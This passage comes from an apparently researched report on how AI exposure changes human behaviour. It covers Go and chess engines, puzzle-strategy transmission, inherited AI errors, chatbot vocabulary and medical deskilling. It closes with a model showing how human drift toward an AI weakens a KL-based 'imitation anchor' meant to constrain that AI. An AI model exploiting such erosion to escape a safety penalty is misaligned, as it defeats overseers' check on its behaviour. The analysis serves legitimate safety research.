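Professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later part of the game, where they cannot prepare with an engine. This fits the complaint that players memorise the opening, but leaves open whether their style has changed anywhere else.

### Unsettled positions in the middle game

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for such a change over the first 200 moves. They measured "strategic tension", which is how much the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens in the others. When tension is high, a single move may affect several groups at once, so a player can't treat each fight separately.

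The calculation starts with KataGo's estimate, for every point on the board, of who will own it at the end. Cerioli and colleagues divide the board into groups of connected stones and contested zones, which are patches of empty points whose ownership is still in doubt. They then place an extra stone on a random empty point, ask how far the expected ownership of each group and zone shifts, and repeat this many times. For a pair *i* and *j*, the strength of the link is

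*w* = exp( −*d*/*L* ) × | average of Δ*i* × Δ*j* | × √( *Ei* × *Ej* ) / 19

Here Δ*i* and Δ*j* are the shifts in ownership, so the link is strong when the same stones consistently affect both. The variable *d* is the distance between the pair, and *L* sets how quickly the link weakens with distance, shrinking from about 11 points on an empty board to about 7 after 200 moves. The factors *Ei* and *Ej* give more weight to links between groups that are close to capture, and to links with large contested zones. Contested zones have no direct links with one another.

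The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix formed by all the links. It depends on both the number of linked areas and the strength of each link. If three areas all have links of strength *w* with one another, the tension is 2*w*, and with five areas it is 4*w*. The "tension load" of a set of games is the sum of the average tension at each of the first 200 moves.

Cerioli and colleagues calculated this load for professional games from 1980 to 2026, in four-year periods with about 150 games each. It was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise in about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Leela Zero's games against itself had slightly more tension than professional games after 2016, with most of the difference around the middle-game peak, so by this measure professionals' play has moved most of the way towards the engine's.

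Better play in general does not seem to explain the rise in tension. In amateur games from 2018 and 2019, tension was extremely high among beginners, who start many local fights, and declined steadily towards the top ranks. If professionals had followed the same trend as they improved, the tension in their games would have fallen.

But players can produce the same tension in quite different ways. For example, amateurs ranked around 10 kyu, well below expert level, have about the same tension load as random moves. Cerioli and colleagues therefore also compared the number of captured stones and the average distance between successive moves. On these two measures, professional games have moved closer to engine games since the 1980s, mostly because players now capture more stones. This makes a real change in style more plausible, but it is far from showing that professionals and engines choose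 the same moves.

Simpler spatial habits did not change in the same way. In 200 games from computer tournaments, programs ranging from amateur level to superhuman played further from the previous move, closer to the edge and less often in contact with enemy stones than people did. Professionals since 2016 have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three. This is only weak evidence against imitation, because nobody would study those tournaments to improve. Many of the games were also mismatches, and Cerioli and colleagues show that mismatched games differ from other games by pairing a strong version of KataGo with a severely restricted one. Professionals do study Leela Zero, but it was already close to human play on these habits, so they had little room to move towards it.

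The timing is a more serious problem for the view that professionals learned from AI how to handle tension. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began soon after Crazy Stone appeared, an early program that searched by playing out many possible continuations. In 2008 such programs were far weaker than professionals, whose openings did not improve even after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone. Professionals probably had some other reason to play more complicated games from 2008. The sample combines Japanese titles with international cups, so a shift in the mix of tournaments or nationalities could also have raised the average. The fitted straight line shows an upward trend over the 47 years, but it cannot separate the effect of engines from that of whatever came before them.

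### Other reasons for playing alike

Players have become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI. Beheim treats each professional game as a link between the two opponents, since they usually discuss it afterwards. In the decades when openings were most varied, the resulting network contained many small communities. It now has a few large ones, and openings are less varied than in the early 1980s, even though there are now about twice as many players. Beheim argues that separate groups preserve different habits, while a well-connected profession settles on a consensus before it has fully explored the alternatives.

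That is a reasonable account of the long decline before 2012, though the evidence is a correlation across a few decades in which much else changed. The internet cannot have started the decline, because online Go servers appeared only in the early 1990s and Beheim dates a sharp shift to about 1985. An opening with both players on neighbouring 4-4 points became popular around then and displaced many rarer ones. Faster communication may have kept the decline going.

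The concentration of standard corner patterns barely changed from 2003 to 2016, while online play and game databases were spreading, then tripled just after a strong engine became available. The internet and larger communities therefore can't easily explain the increase. The military-service comparison also points to engines, since players without access to them did not improve with their colleagues. Connections between players may still have helped the new patterns spread, but engines make those connections less necessary. Players in Tokyo and Seoul can learn the same sequence from KataGo without ever meeting, and a network built only from matches would not include this shared source.

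Go professionals followed trusted authorities before they had engines. Beheim describes a reply for White that was increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised it as a poor move, and it soon vanished from professional play. Beheim's earlier research also found that players choose moves partly because others play them. KataGo can guide players more widely than Go Seigen's opinion on one move in one opening, because it rates every move in any position a player enters.

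People and engines may also agree because both have found good moves. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned partly from human games, so its agreement with people is weak evidence of this. AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, and Beheim argues that such self-taught engines rediscovered much of human opening play. People and these engines both prefer to start on a few familiar points near the corners, and people did so long before they had engines to consult. Neither copied this preference from the other, so their agreement is better evidence that the moves are good.

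Professionals copy an engine because they expect its moves to win, so a change can be both copied and good. For the human reference distribution, the important question is whether people would have made the change without the engine. In the first two moves, they mostly had no change to make. In the corners, professionals had centuries of study to draw on and strong financial reasons to find better sequences, but they had regularly used only one of the five patterns that came to dominate after February 2017.

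## What did engines change in chess, where they arrived earlier?

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 19 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players could not study with Deep Blue because it was never publicly available, but by the late 1990s strong engines ran on home computers. The best of these overtook the best human players between about 2002 and 2006. In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine.

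Much weaker machines had already changed how ordinary players played. Chess computers went on sale in 1977 and reached some countries sooner than others, and *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to estimate their effect. The computers helped people who lacked human training partners, and during the 1980s West German players improved more than Soviet players, who had less access to the computers. But according to INSEAD Knowledge, players who trained with computers were worse at spotting and exploiting human errors, because the machines made different errors. A model trained to imitate these players' games would have learned both the improvement and the weakness.

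### The best players since 1985

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for the effects of home computers and AlphaZero-style engines on elite players. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves, half by these players and half by their opponents. They left out fast games, the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60. Their main measure, accuracy, has a maximum of 100 and falls as a player's moves depart from the engine's best.

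The table shows the statistical model's estimate of when accuracy suddenly rose, and how closely each group's accuracy followed the rating of each year's best engine.

| Group | Sudden rise | Correlation with engine strength |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 overall | None | 0.75 |
| Top 20 under 20 | About 1999 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 over 65 | Mid-2010s | 0.52 |

The young players' rise is the clearest sign that computers helped. It fits the falling age of the youngest grandmasters (the highest title in chess). Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months stood from 1958 to 1991, but by 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. However, home computers also brought game databases and the internet, and chess has no equivalent of the South Korean military service that separated Go players with engines from those without, so the effect of engines is hard to isolate. Bilalić and colleagues call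 their evidence largely circumstantial. The older players' rise may only reflect better data, since few of them played in the early years.

The correlations add little evidence that engines improved human play, because engines and players both improved over these decades, and anything else that grew steadily would also correlate with accuracy. A harder test would be whether players improved most just after the years when engines improved most.

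The top 20 overall improved gradually from the mid-to-late 1990s until the early 2010s, then levelled off. Their match rate with Stockfish rose by only about two percentage points between the mid-1990s and 2010. AlphaZero and its successors brought no further jump. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, analysed 2.8 million decisions and reported gains in the late 1990s and the late 2010s. The larger dataset does not confirm the second gain. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, possibly because of shorter time limits and the move to online tournaments during the pandemic.

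Chess probably differed from Go partly because chess players already had superhuman engines to learn from. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new engines were less than 30 rating points stronger than the old ones, enough to score about 54% of the points in a match between them. In Go, programs went from roughly 2,000 rating points below the best human player to more than 1,000 above. Chess players also had little time to learn from AlphaZero before the data end in 2021. DeepMind released only ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, although Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on the same principles, appeared in 2018.

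Bilalić and colleagues may also have missed a gain because they left out each player's first ten moves. That is about a quarter of a typical master game, which lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023, *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*). In Go, almost all of the measured gain came in the first quarter of the game, so a Go study that left out that quarter would also have found little improvement.

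Players can also change how they play without becoming more accurate. Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013, called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He had begun to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages, and he went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 did not quite match his best years, around 2012 and 2013. Carlsen is one player, and he may be wrong about what changed his style. But his case illustrates why stable accuracy is poor evidence that the distribution of human moves used as a reference is also stable, since players can switch to different moves of equal quality without changing their accuracy.

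Openings show the change more directly. Doknjas's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* describes a way of meeting the Grünfeld Defence that rose sharply in popularity from 2019, when top players were adopting neural-network engines. He reports that players revised lines in all the popular openings because the old and new kinds of engine disagreed.

### Openings that AlphaZero found for itself

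AlphaZero never saw a human game, but during training it discovered and frequently played the 12 most common human openings. As with the self-taught Go engines' rediscovery of familiar first moves, this agreement is fairly good evidence that the openings are sound.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared how AlphaZero arrived at its openings with five centuries of human games. They measured the spread of White's first moves by their entropy (average surprise), in bits rather than nats. The table also converts the entropy to an effective number of first moves, as for openings in Go.

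| | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of first moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million training steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred to advance the king's pawn two squares and slowly added alternatives, while AlphaZero began by giving all 20 legal first moves the same probability and discarded most of them. Part of this contrast arises because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, whereas the human archive mostly preserves games by fairly expert players. The archive's oldest period also contains only 135 games. AlphaZero's final figure probably overstates the variety in its best play, because it reflects the network's preferences before any search and the training games included deliberate randomness.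 Human players widened their choice of first moves over centuries without engines to learn from, so greater variety is not by itself a sign of an engine's influence.

AlphaZero's preferences also depended on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can choose between the Berlin Defence and an older pawn move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability almost as high. The pawn move has a surprise of 0.11 nats under one network and 3.9 nats under another, though the networks differ only because of randomness in training.

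Players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, made it popular by using it to win the world championship in 2000. Many experts now rate the two moves as equally good, and the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* presents the split between training runs as support for that view. But if the world's players had all studied with one of these networks, chance would have decided which defence they adopted, and anyone tracking drift could not have treated their agreement as evidence of which was better.

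### Teaching grandmasters what people do not play

Chess players normally learn from an engine by using it to analyse particular positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people lacked, and then to teach people those ideas.

They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. When AlphaZero searches, it prefers one continuation and rejects others. The researchers looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

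*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

at each step of the continuation, where *z* stands for the network's activations in the position reached. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they sought the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would involve few parts of the network. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so a working version also needs a minimum margin.) For concepts that help AlphaZero to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

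They then kept only the candidates that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if another AI agent got better at such positions after seeing examples of it, and as new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human ones. For each surviving concept, they found positions that illustrated it. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan but the only one that keeps its advantage.

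Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and that their comments suggested they understood its plans.

Four players are too few to establish much. If each was as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. The study compared the players with their own earlier answers, so they may also have improved by getting used to the puzzles or by learning to expect an unnatural move. Researchers could test this by giving other grandmasters AlphaZero positions chosen without reference to any concept. The score measures agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players went on to win more games or remembered the ideas a year later.

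The experiment makes it plausible that the best players can learn some ideas absent from centuries of human games. The novelty filter selects such ideas, so successful teaching would give people habits that an older imitation anchor would heavily penalise.

### Copying moves and avoiding them

Most players learn new moves partly from other players. Lappo and colleagues studied this process in 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated at least 2000, roughly master level. Their simplest model has players copy moves at random from the previous year's games, which leaves each move's expected share unchanged. They then allowed for other influences:

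share next year ∝ share this year × *f*(share this year) × exp( *β* · *y* )

The function *f* describes how a move's popularity affects its growth. The list *y* contains the move's results among all players, its results among the top 50 and its share among the top 50, and *β* gives the weight of each.

White's first moves barely changed over the period, much as first moves in Go soon settled after the disruption that Beheim dates to 2018. Larger changes in chess came several moves later. In the Najdorf Sicilian, a popular defence, a small advance of White's outermost pawn on the king's side spread rapidly. The move's popularity tracked its results among the top 50 players, which suggests that other players were copying them. Strong engines had introduced such pawn moves in several openings, and leading players often have teams to study an engine's suggestions. But the model can't distinguish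 a player who copies a champion from one who sees the champion's game and then checks the move with an engine.

Lappo and colleagues also found that players avoided popular moves. After White advanced the queen's pawn, Black's two main replies each became more popular when they were rarer and less popular when they were common. The effect was small, at most 1.9 percentage points in a year, and the opposite of what Beheim's earlier research found in Go. Lappo and colleagues suggest that engines explain the difference, because chess players can now prepare an answer to any common move in seconds.

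This explanation is plausible, but the model does not test it. It fits a single *f* for each move across 1980 to 2019, so the avoidance could have been just as strong before engines. Fitting the years before and after the late 1990s separately would help test this. Avoidance is also hard to distinguish from a stable mixture of preferences. If half of all players prefer one reply and half prefer the other, a year in which the first is played unusually often will still tend to be followed by a year in which it is played less.

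The evidence that engines make opponents well prepared is more direct. TechSpot reports that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following engine-checked sequences that both players know lead to equality. Two players who have memorised the same sequence can reach a level position without either having made a decision. A player who needs to win therefore has a reason to leave the sequence early, even if that means playing a weaker move. Lappo and colleagues write that professionals commonly play rare moves to take opponents "out of theory", into positions that neither side has studied much. Some of these moves are objectively weak, but the opponent can exploit them only by finding the single good reply.

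A rare move that the engine rates slightly lower can still score better if it leads opponents to make enough extra mistakes. Suppose that, with a win counted as one point and a draw as half a point, the rare move scores 0.02 points less than the engine's first choice against perfect replies, and a mistake by the opponent is worth 0.10 points. Suppose also that a prepared opponent goes wrong in 5% of games after the engine's choice and 40% after the rare move. The extra mistakes are worth 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 points, so the rare move scores 0.015 points more on average. If it becomes popular, opponents will study it, and once they go wrong in fewer than 25% of games, the engine's choice is better again.

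Competition can thus push players away from an engine's first choice as well as towards it. A rare move still appeals because of engines, since it works only while opponents have memorised the engine's answers to everything else. Players can match the engine's first choice less often even as they study with engines more, which complicates the use of match rates to measure drift or detect cheating.

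## Does exposure to machines cause lasting change outside games, and do people take on machines' mistakes?

Records of Go and chess show when play changed, but players mostly chose whether to study with an engine. Experiments can test cause directly by randomly assigning people to learn from a machine or without one. Such experiments have found that people adopt strategies from machines and pass them on to others. People also adopt a machine's mistakes, and can keep making them after they stop using the machine.

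### A strategy that almost nobody found alone

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid 1,155 people to play a puzzle in which short-sighted play limits the score. The player makes ten moves around a network of 12 positions, and each link between positions adds or subtracts points. Only the links leading out of the current position are visible. A player who always takes the best visible link can earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 can reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

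Participants took paths with three losses far less often than random play would have. But a small neural network found the better route after about five minutes of training on 1,000 practice puzzles.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half contained only people. In the other half, trained machines filled three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one of them, and watched and copied that player's solutions to four puzzles. The participant then solved four more puzzles alone, as demonstrations for the next generation. Nobody saw the same puzzle twice, so copying a fixed list of moves didn't help.

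In the human-only populations, one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations seeded with machines, people were still using it in the last generation. In the other six, it reached the second generation but later died out.

In the second generation of the seeded populations, 90% of participants chose to learn from a machine. They did not know which players were machines and mostly picked the player with the highest score, so this is not evidence that people prefer machines as teachers. Nearly everyone also had a machine to pick, because a random draw of five from eight players, three of them machines, includes at least one machine 55 times out of 56.

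The benefit shrank somewhat as people taught one another. Seeded populations outscored human-only ones by 405 points in the second generation and 229 in the fifth, although both estimates are uncertain enough that the true decline could be small. The strategy lasted only in the sense that strangers passed it on several times, each typically spending less than 14 minutes on the study, and nobody tested whether participants remembered it a month later.

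Many participants did understand the strategy. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), reports that 39.8% of later-generation participants in seeded populations described the strategy in writing after learning from someone else, compared with 1.9% in human-only populations. If stating the strategy counts as an action, its surprise was 0.9 nats in seeded populations and 4.0 nats in human-only ones. One participant wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Another, who had not learned the strategy, wrote that choosing negative points "makes no sense, after all". Participants did not see the previous generation's notes, so they must have worked out the idea from the moves. This is better evidence of real learning than the Go records, because the puzzles were always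 new.

The result also weakens the argument that a safety anchor can be trusted because people avoid bad actions independently. Almost 600 people avoided the best available strategy because they disliked early losses, so an anchor built from their play would have heavily penalised a machine for using it.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions under which a machine's discovery will cause lasting change in people's behaviour. People must rarely find the strategy themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and it must be visibly better than what they already do. The researchers had to search for a task that met all three. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without help and could not learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. A computer simulation gave similar results, and it also showed that strategies failed to spread when noisy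 scores hid which ones were better. The conditions fit the Go records reasonably well, since professionals improved mainly in the opening, which is probably the easiest part of the game to learn from an engine.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), people played a related game in chains, some of which included an algorithm with different habits. Human scores rose for a while, but later generations did not keep the gain. People also seemed to copy the algorithm less often than they copied other people who had done about as well.

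Participants had some protection against bad advice because a strategy had to be visibly better for them to adopt it. A machine with a poor strategy would have had a poor score, and they would have chosen another teacher, but outside a puzzle people often have no score to look at.

### Repeating errors after the machine has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a task that was easy to do well without help. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some of them also saw a label from a simulated AI. In two of the experiments, the AI labelled 60 images and got 50 right, but it mislabelled every image with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Later, the researchers had participants continue without the AI.

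In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test with a simulated AI that failed on the opposite mixture of colours. They warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows the share of wrong answers on the kind of image the AI always mislabelled.

| Experiment | With the AI | After the AI had gone | People with no AI so far |
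|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, between 45% and 87% of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed. Practice beforehand did not help. In experiment 3 of the 2023 paper, half the participants did the task alone first and got 7% of these images wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had the AI's advice.

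Lingering inattention does not seem to explain these mistakes, because it should have produced mistakes on other images too, and those error rates stayed close to zero. Participants also saw new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified 58% of these images in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not. In experiment 3 the figures were 74% and 53%. Some participants seem to have shifted the line they drew between healthy and diseased tissue and applied the new one to cases on which the AI had never advised them.

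In experiment 3, 81% of participants reported noticing that the AI made mistakes. Even if the other 19% had followed every wrong label, they would account for only about half of the errors made while the AI was advising. So some people must have followed its wrong labels even though they had noticed that it made mistakes. Following the labels may have seemed reasonable, since the AI was right five times out of six and might have detected something that a quick look would miss.

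The warning probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. The gap between 24% and 15% in the table is not statistically significant. In another experiment in the 2026 paper, with 198 participants, unwarned people got about 28% of these images wrong after the AI was gone, compared with about 14% for warned people, and the overall effect of the warning was significant. The researchers in both papers tested people alone soon after they had used the AI. The 2023 paper describes an influence "in the long term", but the unassisted images came directly after the assisted ones. The participants were students and online volunteers diagnosing a fictional disease. For professionals, Vicente and Matute can cite only a case study, in which clinicians seem to have guessed an AI model's criteria and adopted them unintentionally.

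### A small bias that grew in a network

The AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) learned its error from people, whereas Vicente and Matute designed theirs to be wrong. Fifty participants saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and showed it 300 new sets, again half of each kind. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of them.

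The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. Suppose that the answers were pure chance, with 53% of them "sad". A program that always predicts "sad" will be right 53% of the time. A program that predicts "sad" 53% of the time, at random, will be right only

0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%

of the time. Training a program to predict as many answers as possible therefore pushes it towards giving the commoner answer every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with two more networks. One learned from random answers, 53% of them "sad", and labelled every set "more sad". The other learned from nearly perfect answers with the same 3-point tilt, and its own tilt was also 3 points. The participants' real answers were right 63% of the time, and the network that learned from them fell in between.

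An imitation anchor doesn't have to exaggerate in this way. If engineers train it by minimising average surprise and then use its full probabilities, it should give "sad" an average probability of about 53%. It exaggerates when they keep only its most likely answer.

Fifty new participants then did the task with the biased network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The important measure is their first answer on each trial, given before they saw the network's. Before working with the network, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With it, their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, most of the way to the network's 65%.

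Participants paired with another person's answers showed no such change, partly because these human partners were less biased than the network, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. Participants' beliefs about the partner also mattered. The final figure was 55.3% when the researchers presented the network as a person, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

The same kind of influence can improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their estimates by 2 points. Relative to the variation between participants, the two effects were equally large, yet participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced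 them more. People who underestimate a faulty system's influence on them are less able to correct for it.

Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their main experiment covers only one pass through it, from people to a network to other people. They measured the new participants' bias while the network was still answering, and they leave open whether the bias lasts. The tissue experiments suggest that some of it would last at least a few minutes.

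### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for years. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for signs that chatbots had changed how people speak. Written text would not have worked, because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them.

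The researchers first scored words by how much more often they appear in text that ChatGPT has edited than in the human original. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and used a classifier to keep the unscripted conversations, about 825,000 episodes in the current version of the paper. For each word, they tracked the share of episodes containing it every month. To estimate how that share would have changed without ChatGPT, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other words' shares that had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

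The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all topics | +9% | −35% |

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common. The typical peak was about 50% above the control. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high after "delve" had declined. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false ChatGPT release dates well before the real one, they found no rise.

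A 44% increase in a word's frequency lowers its surprise by only 0.36 nats, which is tiny compared with the change in Go's corner patterns. Some of the increase could also be measurement error, because the classifier used to filter out scripted episodes is right about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the episodes it kept were scripted, "delve" would need to have become 5.4 times as common in those scripts to produce the whole increase. That is a lot, but scientific writers' use of the word rose very sharply in the same period, so scripts could explain part of the effect.

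The later fall began around the time that OpenAI released GPT-4o to free users and "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also use the word less, but reduced exposure alone should only have returned speakers to their old habits. The drop below the control suggests that some speakers now avoid the word because they associate it with AI. If so, the fall is also drift caused by AI, even though it moved people away from the early models' vocabulary. A study that compared speech only before ChatGPT and at the moment when the two lines crossed would have found no change in "delve".

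Yakura and colleagues also tested the cause directly, in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", assigned at random. Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks and described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. The result shows that a short exchange with a chatbot can change which words people use soon afterwards. It does not show that a chatbot has more influence than a human partner would, or that the change lasts until the next day.

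*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 science, technology and discussion podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after it. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Fourteen of the 20 rose and six fell, and the falls for "crucial" and "realm" were statistically significant. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it was used so rarely that the change could be chance.

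Changes in subject matter could account for some of the increase. "Align" and "surpass" are among the five words that rose significantly, and technology podcasts had reason after 2022 to talk about aligning AI and about machines surpassing people. The researchers matched the number of episodes from each podcast but not their length, so the Lex Fridman podcast's share of the words rose from 21% in the earlier period to 31% in the later one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase. The synthetic control and the picture game give better reason to think that AI caused at least part of it.

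### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

People can also change because they stop practising something a machine now does for them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in bowel examinations at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the video while the doctor works. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

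After the centres introduced the AI, they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

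The study compared detection rates before and after the AI arrived, without randomising exposure or tracking comparable centres that had not yet introduced the AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for other reasons. This is a serious possibility because, even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is more than the 22.4% found without it but still below the rate before the AI arrived. Either the doctors lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, or something else also lowered the rate. Such a fast loss of skill would be surprising, since all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations each. They may instead have got used to the AI's help and searched less carefully on days without it.

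If the decline is real, the doctors became less like the AI, because they missed growths that it would have marked, whereas participants in the tissue experiments became more like the AI by repeating its particular errors. A measure of how closely people resemble the AI would record these as opposite changes, though exposure to AI caused both.

### Four kinds of drift

Researchers can tell from a record of behaviour that people have changed, but often not why. To find out, they have to take the AI away and see where people now do well or badly. People who have learned something make better decisions even in new situations, whereas people who have memorised the AI's choices do so only in familiar ones. People who have absorbed the AI's errors make the same mistakes it does, while those who have lost skill may make different ones. One person can show several of these changes at once. The spread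 of ChatGPT's vocabulary doesn't fit any of them perfectly. It is closest to absorbed error, because speakers took up "delve" without any sign that it was better than "explore", although using the word is not a mistake.

| Kind of drift | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | People in Brinkmann and colleagues' seeded populations solved new puzzles better, and 40% could state the strategy | The strategy died out in six of 15 populations, and nobody tested memory after the session |
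| Memorising | Go professionals improved mostly in the opening, where positions in the corners recur | Openings may simply be easier to learn from an engine, and win rates may hide later progress |
| Absorbing errors | In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people got 18% to 33% of the critical images wrong after the AI had gone, against 5% to 7% without it | The tests came within minutes, on an invented disease |
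| Losing skill | In Budzyń and colleagues' study, detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | There were no control centres, and detection with AI was also below the earlier rate |

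## What happens to an anchor when the human behaviour beneath it moves?

An imitation anchor can lose most of its force after only a small share of people have copied the AI. If 10% of people act exactly as the AI does, KL(AI from human) cannot exceed 2.3 nats, however strange the AI's behaviour was before anyone copied it. This drift can weaken an anchor that engineers fit to newer records, but it does not affect one they have already fitted and frozen.

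A simple model of drift treats new human behaviour as a mixture of the old behaviour and the AI's. For each action *a*,

new(*a*) = (1 − *s*) × old(*a*) + *s* × AI(*a*)

where *s* is the share of behaviour that people have taken over from the AI. Researchers already use this form to estimate how much of a body of text came from language models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies it to scientific papers and their peer reviews, with one set of word frequencies for human writing and another for a model's paraphrases of it. The estimated share is the one that makes the observed sentences most probable. A scientist who has merely picked up a chatbot's vocabulary will raise the estimate too, but an anchor fitted to the same text would also treat the two cases alike.

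No term in the mixture is negative, so new(*a*) is at least *s* × AI(*a*). For every action the AI takes, the ratio AI(*a*) / new(*a*) is therefore at most 1/*s*. KL(AI from human) is the average logarithm of that ratio over the AI's own actions, which gives

KL(AI from new) ≤ ln(1/*s*) = −ln(*s*)

The limit on the divergence does not depend on how people behaved before. It is 6.9 nats when 0.1% of people copy the AI, 4.6 nats at 1% and 2.3 nats at 10%. The divergence equals the limit when people previously did none of the things the AI does.

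If the AI was already fairly close to people, a different limit is the tighter one:

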